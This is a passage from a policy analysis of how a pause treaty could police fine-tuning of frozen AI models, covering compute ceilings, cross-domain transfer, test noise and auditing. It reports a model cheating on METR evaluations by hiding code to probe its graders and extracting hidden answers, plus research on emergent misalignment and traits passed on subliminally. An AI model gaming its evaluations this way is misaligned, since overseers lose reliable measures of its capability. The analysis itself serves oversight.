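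A faster method matters only where the compute ceiling was limiting developers. A method that raises the highest score a run can reach is worse for a pause, because it may allow gains that were impossible before with any amount of compute. A compute ceiling can't prevent this, so the restrictions on research in the MIRI draft would have to.

The ceilings in these experiments also depend on the method, so a plateau is a poor guarantee of safety. Khatri and colleagues' early runs with DeepSeek's published RL method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

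### Gains that need no training at all

A model's performance would keep improving even if its weights were completely frozen. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into three types. Inference gain comes from spending more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it think for longer. Systems gain comes from better software and tools around the model. Asset gain comes from access to something its developers didn't have, such as classified data. The paper also counts fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as systems gain, so a freeze would prevent some gains of that type.

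A model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers used a new way of spending extra compute on each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a debugger and a code browser, became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software.

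Pistillo and Villalobos roughly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. That would be too expensive for ordinary customer queries, but an attacker looking for a single serious flaw might pay for it.

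Making a model think for longer has limits. In the s1 experiments, the researchers did this by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, but the gains levelled off after six extensions, and extending its thinking too often sent it into repetitive loops. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and concluded that longer thinking doesn't yet help on tasks that depend mainly on knowledge. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step, which had been worth a ninefold increase in pretraining on some tests, helped newer models less.

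The gains from fine-tuning and from running compute also depend on each other. Muennighoff and colleagues gave their original model up to 64 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, but it still didn't match the fine-tuned version. A small amount of training had taught the model to make better use of long thinking. Goemans and colleagues make the same point about RL in general, and cite the philosopher Toby Ord for the view that extra running compute was an important part of the success of reasoning models. So a permitted fine-tuning run could make possible much larger gains from running compute, which no training limit covers.

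### What ceilings of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 33% would stop

The table applies four possible ceilings to the runs above. Most of the shares are estimates, and R1-Zero's share depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations or chip time.

| Ceiling | In FLOP for Model B | What it would have allowed | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^23 | s1 (at most 0.013%), WebGPT, the verifier, Toolformer | Request 3 (0.128%), InstructGPT (0.3%), probably R1-Zero (0.3% to 3.7%) |
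| 1% | 10^24 | Request 3 and InstructGPT as well | R1-Zero, if one counts chip time |
| 10% | 10^25 | All of R1's training after V3 (about 5% by chip time) | Almost nothing, though training on cleaned scientific text comes close |
| 33% | 3.3 × 10^25 | Everything described here | Nothing |

A ceiling of 10% or 33% is therefore too high for a pause. Either would affect only RL campaigns much larger than DeepSeek's, like those the biggest companies now run, and would still leave those campaigns plenty of room. A 1% ceiling would stop the largest campaigns but still allow every low-compute technique, along with Request 3.

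A 0.1% ceiling is the only one of the four that would hinder a well-resourced developer, and it is looser than the table suggests. With the counting rules used here, the RL share depends only on the number of tokens, because the size of the model cancels out:

share = (10 × rollout tokens) / (6 × pretraining tokens)

R1-Zero's training on 27 billion tokens came to 0.3% of V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens. Model B was trained on 83 trillion tokens, so an identical campaign on it would come to 0.05% of its training and would be legal.

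Any compute ceiling high enough to allow the refusal fix would also allow a run like s1. On Model B, which has about six times as many parameters as the model s1 used, the s1 recipe would take roughly 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, slightly less than the 1.8 × 10^20 needed for Request 1. A 0.1% ceiling would allow more than 600 such runs, even if it applied to their combined compute. Many of them would probably achieve little on a model that was already good at the skill being trained. But a run aimed at a neglected skill might achieve a lot, and only a rule about data or a test of the resulting model would catch it.

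## Whether narrow training changes only narrow abilities

A ban on coding tasks limits Model B's coding ability only if training on other subjects doesn't also improve that ability. Since 2025, several groups have studied this by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Most used open models with 1.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to a model of Model B's size.

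### From mathematics to code

The French company Mistral found a lot of transfer between maths and programming. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train one copy of a 24-billion-parameter model only on maths problems and another only on programming problems. They then tested both copies on AIME, a maths contest, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

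| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 32.2% | 22.7% |
| Maths only | 62.5% | 38.3% |
| Code only | 49.7% | 42.7% |

In Mistral's experiments, training on maths raised the coding score by 15.6 points, 78% of the 20-point gain from training on coding. Training on coding produced 58% of the maths gain from training on maths. The models also got better at questions about images, although this training used only text, and one such score rose by 12 points to 52.1%. Some other skills hardly changed. For example, the larger model's score for following instructions went from 86.8% to 87.4%.

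Other papers report similar results. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that RL on maths alone raised the coding scores of models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and its follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), repeated the finding from stronger starting models. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model only to resolve issues in real software projects, and the model also improved at maths and general language understanding. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer, and found that RL on about 800 debugging and system-work tasks improved their performance in other categories.

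Suppose a pause bans coding tasks, and Model B's developer asks to train a maths tutor instead. In the invented example used for the capability rule, Request 3 raised the coding score by 12 points. At Mistral's ratio, a comparable amount of maths practice would raise it by about 9 points, and an inspector would find no code in the data. Leaving maths open may even be worse than leaving coding open. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) compared maths-only and code-only RL and found that the gains from maths training spread more widely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), maths training improved every other subject tested, while writing database queries gained least from training on other skills.

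### Subjects that gain little from other training

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They compared each of 18 RL-trained open models with its earlier version on 16 tests. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the developers had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both.

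Because those developers had all used different methods, the team also ran its own experiment. It trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on maths, one on code, and one on subjects that depend on knowledge. The maths copy improved at coding but got worse at questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The knowledge copy improved at maths but got worse in its own field.

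In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance. They trained an open model with 4 billion parameters, fresh from pretraining, on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The table gives the change in percentage points on each test.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
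| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Maths scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model practised, and logic training helped maths almost as much as maths training did. Logic and puzzles each improved much more with training on their own kind of problem. The team suspects the model had seen plenty of maths in pretraining, so practice at any kind of reasoning brought out that ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer the same explanation after training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. Maths, code and science gained from training in other subjects, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output needed training of their own. Scores on the hardest tests in every subject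 rose little with training in other subjects.

This pattern makes a ban on particular subjects less effective. Hacking draws on programming, which is common in pretraining data, so training on other subjects can probably bring out hacking skills.

Some of the measured transfer probably doesn't reflect better scientific ability, though. Yang and colleagues tested science with GPQA, which offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. Their model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After maths training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. It may only have learned to finish its answers in the right format, which Model B can already do.

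A model can also appear to lose a skill because of how it formats its answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths problems. Its score on one set of short programming exercises rose from 70% to 82%, but its score on another fell from 65% to 39%. The model is unlikely to have become both much better and much worse at writing short programs. In a separate run on coding problems, the team traced some of the losses in other subjects to answers that the scoring software couldn't extract.

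The most relevant experiments for Model B are those on models that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, and their results are mixed. When Li and colleagues started from the fine-tuned version of their model, coding practice raised its score on a maths test from 69% to 72%, but maths practice lowered its average coding score from 73% to 66%. In *ROSS* (2026), retraining a much newer model with 35 billion parameters on maths alone improved every coding and instruction-following score the team measured. Retraining it on code changed its maths contest scores by less than three points, raising two and lowering one. So transfer to a well-trained model can be large, small or negative, and nobody seems able to predict which.

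### Why the same data helps one model and hurts another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. They attribute this to RL mostly changing how often a model uses each strategy it already has. They compared one model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier attempts at that question.

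In the team's simplified mathematical model, training on one subject favours certain strategies, and on a new task the model ends up choosing only among those, in the same proportions as before. That gives

chance of picking a strategy that works = P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

where both probabilities come from the model before training. Suppose Model B approaches a new kind of problem with strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and that maths practice favours B and C. If only C works on the new problem, Model B's chance of picking it rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. If only A works, its chance falls from 50% to zero. Two models with different starting habits could therefore move in opposite directions after identical training.

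If this is right, an inspector can't predict a run's side effects from its data alone, because they also depend on the model's existing habits. Testing the model with a single attempt at each task may miss them too. On a planning task that neither model had trained on, one model's success rate on a single attempt fell after maths training, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts rose. That increase would matter to an attacker who can check whether an exploit worked.

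The mathematical model also predicts that supervised fine-tuning does more damage than RL, because it reinforces only the strategies in the examples, while RL reinforces any strategy that earns a reward. The experiments mostly support this. One of the two models tested got worse at everything outside maths after supervised training on another model's solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that supervised training on maths often hurt performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning, while RL on 47,000 maths examples did not.

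### Insecure code and hidden traits

Two findings from 2025 show that training data can change a model in ways the data's subject matter doesn't suggest, though both concern behaviour more than capability.

Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. None of the training schedules they tried clearly reduced the wider harm while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, they could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

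An inspector could have spotted the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' data, but the data in the second finding contained no visible sign of the trait it passed on. Cloud and colleagues prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, it sometimes picked up the obsession, even though the data never mentioned cats. They call this subliminal learning, and they found it only when the teacher and the student shared the same base model.

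A pause would make that condition easy to meet. With no new frontier models to train, developers would keep fine-tuning the same few frozen ones, often on text that another version of the same model had written. If one version of Model B had learned to deceive users, training another version on its harmless-looking translations might pass the habit on.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But its experiments used models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

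A model doesn't get better at hacking by becoming fond of cats or willing to give harmful advice. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that a developer could hide a dangerous skill from an inspector in a list of numbers, but stronger evidence against treating a run as safe because its data look harmless. A capability rule would miss the change in the insecure-code models, just as it would miss a model becoming more deceptive.

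### What safety training does to general ability

Exempting safety work from a task limit also depends on safety training not making models much more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) gave an early reason to doubt this. It compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general ability and training compute, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. But the study compared different models, so it doesn't show that safety training itself makes a model more capable.

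Most direct measurements suggest that narrow training also changes other abilities. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe, and safety training afterwards restored its safety but weakened its reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the more effective safety data in that experiment also reduced the model's ability more. The survey also describes earlier work in which RL with human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

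Researchers are trying to remove this loss. One method, described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training, and another uses examples with shorter reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a third method and defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, so there is no tax if the score stays level or rises. This definition suits developers who want to avoid losing ability, but regulators in a pause would care more about a rise, which it does not distinguish from no change.

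So Request 1 would probably leave Model B slightly less capable, which supports exempting the request. A problem arises if the developer then asks to repair the damage. Suppose the refusal fix lowers Model B's coding score by 3 points, and the developer wants to add reasoning practice to recover them. The purpose is still to complete a safety fix, but the extra training could raise Model B well above its old score. A drafter could allow such repairs only up to the base model's score, which would mean adding a capability test to the task limit.

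### Sorting runs by purpose or by data

A fine-tuning run's purpose is a poor guide to which skills it will improve. Hu and colleagues group medicine with law and finance as knowledge-heavy fields. Among the open models they tested, those trained on knowledge-heavy data such as financial questions gained 21.4 points in maths and 12.2 in coding, more than they gained on knowledge-heavy tasks. A company using the medical exemption in good faith could therefore also make its model better at coding.

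Reading the training data helps more, but the restricted categories have to be broad. A rule meant to limit coding ability would also have to cover RL on maths, logic, science and any other task that rewards multi-step reasoning. It would have to cover supervised training on worked solutions too, since s1 needed only 1,000 of them. Refusal examples and ordinary text in a new language could still be allowed, although the evidence on languages is thin because most of these experiments used problems with checkable answers. Medical RL and the fix for Model B's cheating on programming tasks would both lose their exemptions.

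Inspectors wouldn't catch subliminal learning by reading the training examples. They would need a record of which model wrote each one, and the rule could bar text from any model whose behaviour nobody had tested.

An inspector could also require a small trial run, with tests in every dangerous subject, before approving a full one. In Hu and colleagues' maths experiment, the gap between gains in maths and gains elsewhere widened as training went on, so a short trial might overestimate the spread to other subjects, which is safer than underestimating it. But in a similar test, Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the first 200 steps of their runs to predict scores up to step 350, and the predictions held up well for maths but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

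## How small a change in capability tests can detect

Trial runs and the capability rule both need a test that can distinguish a real gain from luck. In the invented example, Model B scores 60 out of 100 on a coding test and the margin is 2 points. A language model generates text partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A test also contains only some of the problems it could have included. Both kinds of chance can move the score even when the weights haven't changed.

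### Sampling error on a 500-question test

If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions right, the typical size of the chance variation in its score, called the standard error, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score near 50% on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2.2 points. A capability rule compares two scores, each with its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. If the two models are equally able, the measured difference will be within about 6.2 points of zero (1.96 standard errors) 95% of the time.

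A 2-point margin is much too tight for such a test. A fine-tuned version of Model B with the same ability as the base model would exceed the margin 26% of the time, while a version that had really gained 5 points would stay within it 17% of the time. If inspectors used three such tests, for cyberattacks, biology and AI research, a model whose ability had not changed would fail at least one of them about 60% of the time.

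Adding questions narrows the interval slowly. Getting it down to 2 points either way takes 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,800 questions, nearly ten times as many, to cut the error to about a third.

### Shared questions and repeated attempts

Testers can detect much smaller changes by giving both versions of the model the same questions, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. The difference in score comes only from questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If D is the share of such questions, n is the total number of questions, and the real change is small, the standard error of the difference is about √(D / n).

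| Share of questions with different results | Standard error, 500 questions | 95% interval | Questions needed for 2 points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as if the runs were unrelated) | 3.2 points | ±6.2 | 4,800 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | ±3.9 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | ±2.8 | 960 |

Testing a model several times on each question reduces the remaining random variation. Suppose Model B always solves a quarter of the questions, never solves another quarter, and has an even chance on the rest. Two runs of the same weights would then disagree on a quarter of the questions, and the interval would be 4.4 points either way. With eight attempts at each question, it would shrink to about 1.5 points.

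However, repeating questions can't correct for which ones were chosen. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of success by 20 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. Overall ability is unchanged, but a different set of 500 questions might contain more from one half than the other. This adds a standard error of 0.9 points, even with unlimited attempts. Groups of similar questions make this worse, because a model that fails one will often fail the others, so 500 questions in 50 groups of ten can provide much less information than 500 unrelated ones.

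### Why long tasks are harder to measure

The skills that matter most for a pause, such as breaking into a network or running a research project, involve tasks that can take a person hours or days. Tests of these skills have far fewer than 500 questions. The best-known measure is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs.

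In a post on its methods in March, METR (2026) explains that a model usually gets eight attempts at each of about 230 software tasks. METR then fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate the interval around h, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts at random from its results and refits the curve each time.

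In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, says the test is nearly saturated at this level, so it barely distinguishes strong models from one another. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

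METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. Doubling the horizon would then raise the model's success on a task at the old horizon from 50% to about 60%. A rise from 50% to 52% at that length corresponds to a horizon only 14% longer, but METR says its intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

These intervals exaggerate the problem for a capability rule, though, because they mostly reflect which tasks METR happened to include, and both versions of Model B would attempt the same tasks. Errors in the human times also partly cancel when models are compared. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, finds that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the estimated doubling time, which depends on comparisons between models, moved by less than 10% in every variation.

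Some errors don't cancel. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the careless failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Under a rule based on the 50% horizon, a developer could therefore make a model more reliable on short tasks and lower its measured capability.

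Equal percentage increases in time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule that allowed every model a 20% longer horizon would therefore be stricter for some than for others.

### The same weights with a different harness

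A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory during a test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't depend on any one developer's software, and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. An inspector who switched from the first harness to the second after a refusal fix would have seen the score rise by 37 points, even if the fix hadn't made the model more capable.

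METR had a milder version of this problem when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework built by the UK's AI Security Institute. It ran the same tasks on both.

| Model | Horizon on Vivaria | Horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
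| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Task-by-task comparisons found statistically significant differences for only GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better on Vivaria. The other differences, including the 34% rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5, may be due to chance. On METR's larger set of tasks, the harness made little difference for the three models it retested. Even so, the table suggests that using one harness for every model doesn't guarantee equal elicitation, because a harness can suit one model better than another. A developer could raise Model B's score by fine-tuning it to work smoothly with the inspectors' harness, without much change in what it could do elsewhere.

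How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with that harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests that would judge it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
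|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a developer trained GPT-5.6 Sol to stop cheating and changed nothing else, METR's usual scoring would probably show a gain, as with Model B's cheating fix. Counting the cheating as success would avoid that false alarm, but it would also credit the base model with tasks it can't do honestly, which could hide real gains. The better remedy is to fix the flaws that the model exploited and retest both versions.

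### Full, leaked and faulty tests

A test can't measure further gains once a model gets nearly everything right, and better elicitation brings models to that point sooner. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that elicits more of its ability than the standard one does, so it could improve a great deal without breaching a rule based on that score. The standard harness leaves 37 points of room to measure gains, but it underestimates what Astra can do.

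The obvious remedy is harder tests, and in early 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests that would challenge world-class experts and take them days. It warned that the science of evaluation wasn't ready for rules that depend on measured capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still described the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

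According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, that update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for models to improve. But when people score the work, their disagreements add another source of error, and inspectors from rival governments might disagree a lot.

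Questions can also leak. METR's January task suite includes 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. Dropping them changed most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is especially good at the kind of optimisation problem in some of them. Four public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, account for almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 on the public set. Whatever the cause, a few tasks changed the result by far more than a tight margin would allow.

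Training Model B towards the test during a pause would usually hurt its developer, because the model would appear to have gained more than it had. Training towards the test before the pause would be more useful to the developer. Suppose 5 of Model B's 60 points came from memorised answers. During the pause, the developer could let the model forget those answers and add 5 points of real skill without changing the score. Fresh questions would reveal the gain, since the base model would score 55 on them and the new version 60.

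Some test questions are faulty. OpenAI judged in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software, were broken. If no correct solution could pass those tasks, a model that gained 2 points on the sound ones would gain only 1.4 on the whole test. The errors are the same before and after fine-tuning, so they matter less to a capability rule than to a comparison with a fixed level. But a model can learn the quirks of a faulty test, which raises its score without making it a better programmer.

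Even a precise test score may be a poor measure of how well a model does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with data on how AI companies use their own models. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizons are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. His comparison is still good evidence that a gain on a test can be much larger than the gain in useful work.

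A point also represents a different amount of capability on different tests. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch index corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. A two-point gain would then mean tasks about a third longer. A treaty that set a margin of "2 points" would allow very different gains depending on the test.

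### What testers can do about it

Private questions avoid the problem of leaked questions as long as they stay private. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping a representative private set and measuring how far its results differ from the public ones. During a pause, testers could write new questions for each comparison and give them to both the fine-tuned model and the sealed base model. This would be affordable for short questions, but slow and expensive for tasks that take a skilled person several days.

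Using several tests for each dangerous skill dilutes the effect of one faulty or leaked test. The average of four unrelated 500-question tests has half the error of one test. But scores should be averaged only within a skill, since an index that combines skills can hide a dangerous gain in one of them. Estimates from a broad index can also remain uncertain even with a lot of data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's eleven-week study inside Anthropic, which estimated from the company's own index that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR compared two rates of progress, which is harder than comparing two models, but a government would need that comparison if it adjusted limits according to the speed of progress.

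Equal elicitation should also cover the harness. Testers would try the same set of harnesses on both versions and use each version's best result, so that the comparison depends less on how well one harness suits one version. Both versions need the same number of harnesses because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. A model may also do worse on a test than it could, whether or not its developer intended this, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal it.

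The last reply is to base the margin on the test's known error instead of choosing a round number. For the rule to flag an unchanged model only one time in twenty, the margin has to be 1.65 standard errors. With that margin, a real rise has to be about 2.5 standard errors for the test to detect it four times in five. The table applies this to several designs, assuming that two versions of a model get different results on 20% of the questions when they take the same test.

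| Test | Standard error | Margin | Smallest rise caught four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short questions, different for each version | 3.2 points | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| 500 short questions, shared | 2.0 points | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 short questions, shared | 1.0 point | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 4,800 short questions, shared | 0.6 points | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 31 long tasks, shared, one attempt each | 8.0 points | 13 | 20 |
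| 31 long tasks, shared, eight attempts each | 2.8 points at best | 4.7 | 7 |

The last row assumes that all the disagreement between the two versions comes from chance, which repeated attempts can average out. If fine-tuning helps with some long tasks and hurts with others, the true figure is between the last two rows.

Testing at every doubling of compute, which the early gains in Request 3 seemed to require, makes false alarms more common. That run would need about 13 checkpoints. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, an unchanged model would fail at least one test about half the time if the results were independent. Testers could repeat any failed test on fresh questions before stopping the run. An unchanged model would then fail both tests at a given checkpoint only once in 400 cases, but the second test would also clear a fifth of the models that had really made the gain being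 tested for. Retesting would also take time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a newly released model, or may skip it, because its capacity is limited.

A drafter also has to decide who has the burden of proof. If inspectors must prove that a model's capability has increased, a noisy test favours the developer, who has little reason to help improve it. The rule could instead require the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that any gain is below a stated limit. Drug regulators do the same when they require a company to show that a new medicine isn't worse than the old one by more than a set amount. An unchanged model would pass four times in five if the limit was about 2.5 standard errors, so the last column of the table also gives the tightest practical limit under this version. The developer would then have a reason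 to use more questions and attempts to make the test less noisy. This seems better for a pause, though it would block some harmless refusal fixes until someone retested them.

### The smallest rise a rule could enforce

The formula allows a limit of about 2.5 points on short questions with checkable answers, if both versions are tested side by side on 2,000 private questions. It leaves out the error that faulty questions, changes in answer format and a harness that suits one version better would add. A limit of about 5 points is probably the tightest that two rival governments could enforce today without regular disputes over harmless runs. The 2-point margin in the Model B example is too small.

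On tasks that take a person a day or more, the smallest change the tests can detect is closer to 10 points, or roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A larger set of long tasks would lower this threshold, and METR's November update is a step toward that.

In the invented example, Request 3 would raise Model B's coding score by 12 points. On the curve assumed earlier, the gain would reach 5 points after about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.5% of the planned run, so a good test of short questions would detect it early. If long tasks followed the same curve, the gain wouldn't reach 10 points until about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a fifth of the way through the run.

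## What an auditor would have to see under each rule

A test result proves little unless the tester had the right copy of the model and the developer wasn't training another one elsewhere. A rival government would want evidence of both. The table lists what inspectors would need to see for Model B.

| | Compute ceiling | Data-and-task limit | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | Chip counts, running times, job logs, token counts | Training data, training code, the programs that score rollouts | Test results for the sealed base model and each new version |
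| Who holds it | The developer and the data centre's operator, unless inspectors install their own meters | The developer and its data suppliers | The developer holds the weights and testers hold the private questions |
| When a breach would show | Before a declared run starts, or within hours if inspectors monitor the chips | Before a declared run starts, otherwise perhaps only when someone reports it | Days or weeks after training, when the tests finish |
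| What the developer must reveal | How many chips it has and what they are doing | Nearly everything about how it trains | Unreleased models, but little about how it made them |

### Checking a declared FLOP count

An inspector can estimate a run's compute in two ways and compare the results. The training code and data give the number of active parameters and tokens for the formulas. The data centre's records give the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose Model B's developer books 1,000 H100s for 36 hours to carry out Request 3. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 3.57 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so

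1,000 chips × 36 hours × 3.57 × 10^18 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This matches the formula's result of 1.28 × 10^23, although a chip running at full speed on 8-bit numbers could do twice as much.

The two estimates can differ much more for RL. At the assumed speed, DeepSeek's chip time for R1-Zero would be enough for 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's fine-tuning limit and far above the 10^22 or so that the token formula gave. An inspector with only the chip records couldn't have told DeepSeek's run from an illegal one. The inspector would also need to know the number of rollouts and their lengths.

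Chip records are useful only if they cover every chip. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100s into a declared facility and register the chips, with serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The treaty's technical body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power, heat and network traffic inside the facilities. If these didn't give it enough assurance, countries would have to switch off the chips. The draft's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities.

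Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find hidden data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

### Why small ceilings are hard to check

How long a run takes depends on how many chips share the work. The table uses the same assumed speed and assumes the work divides perfectly, which it wouldn't for small runs on very large clusters.

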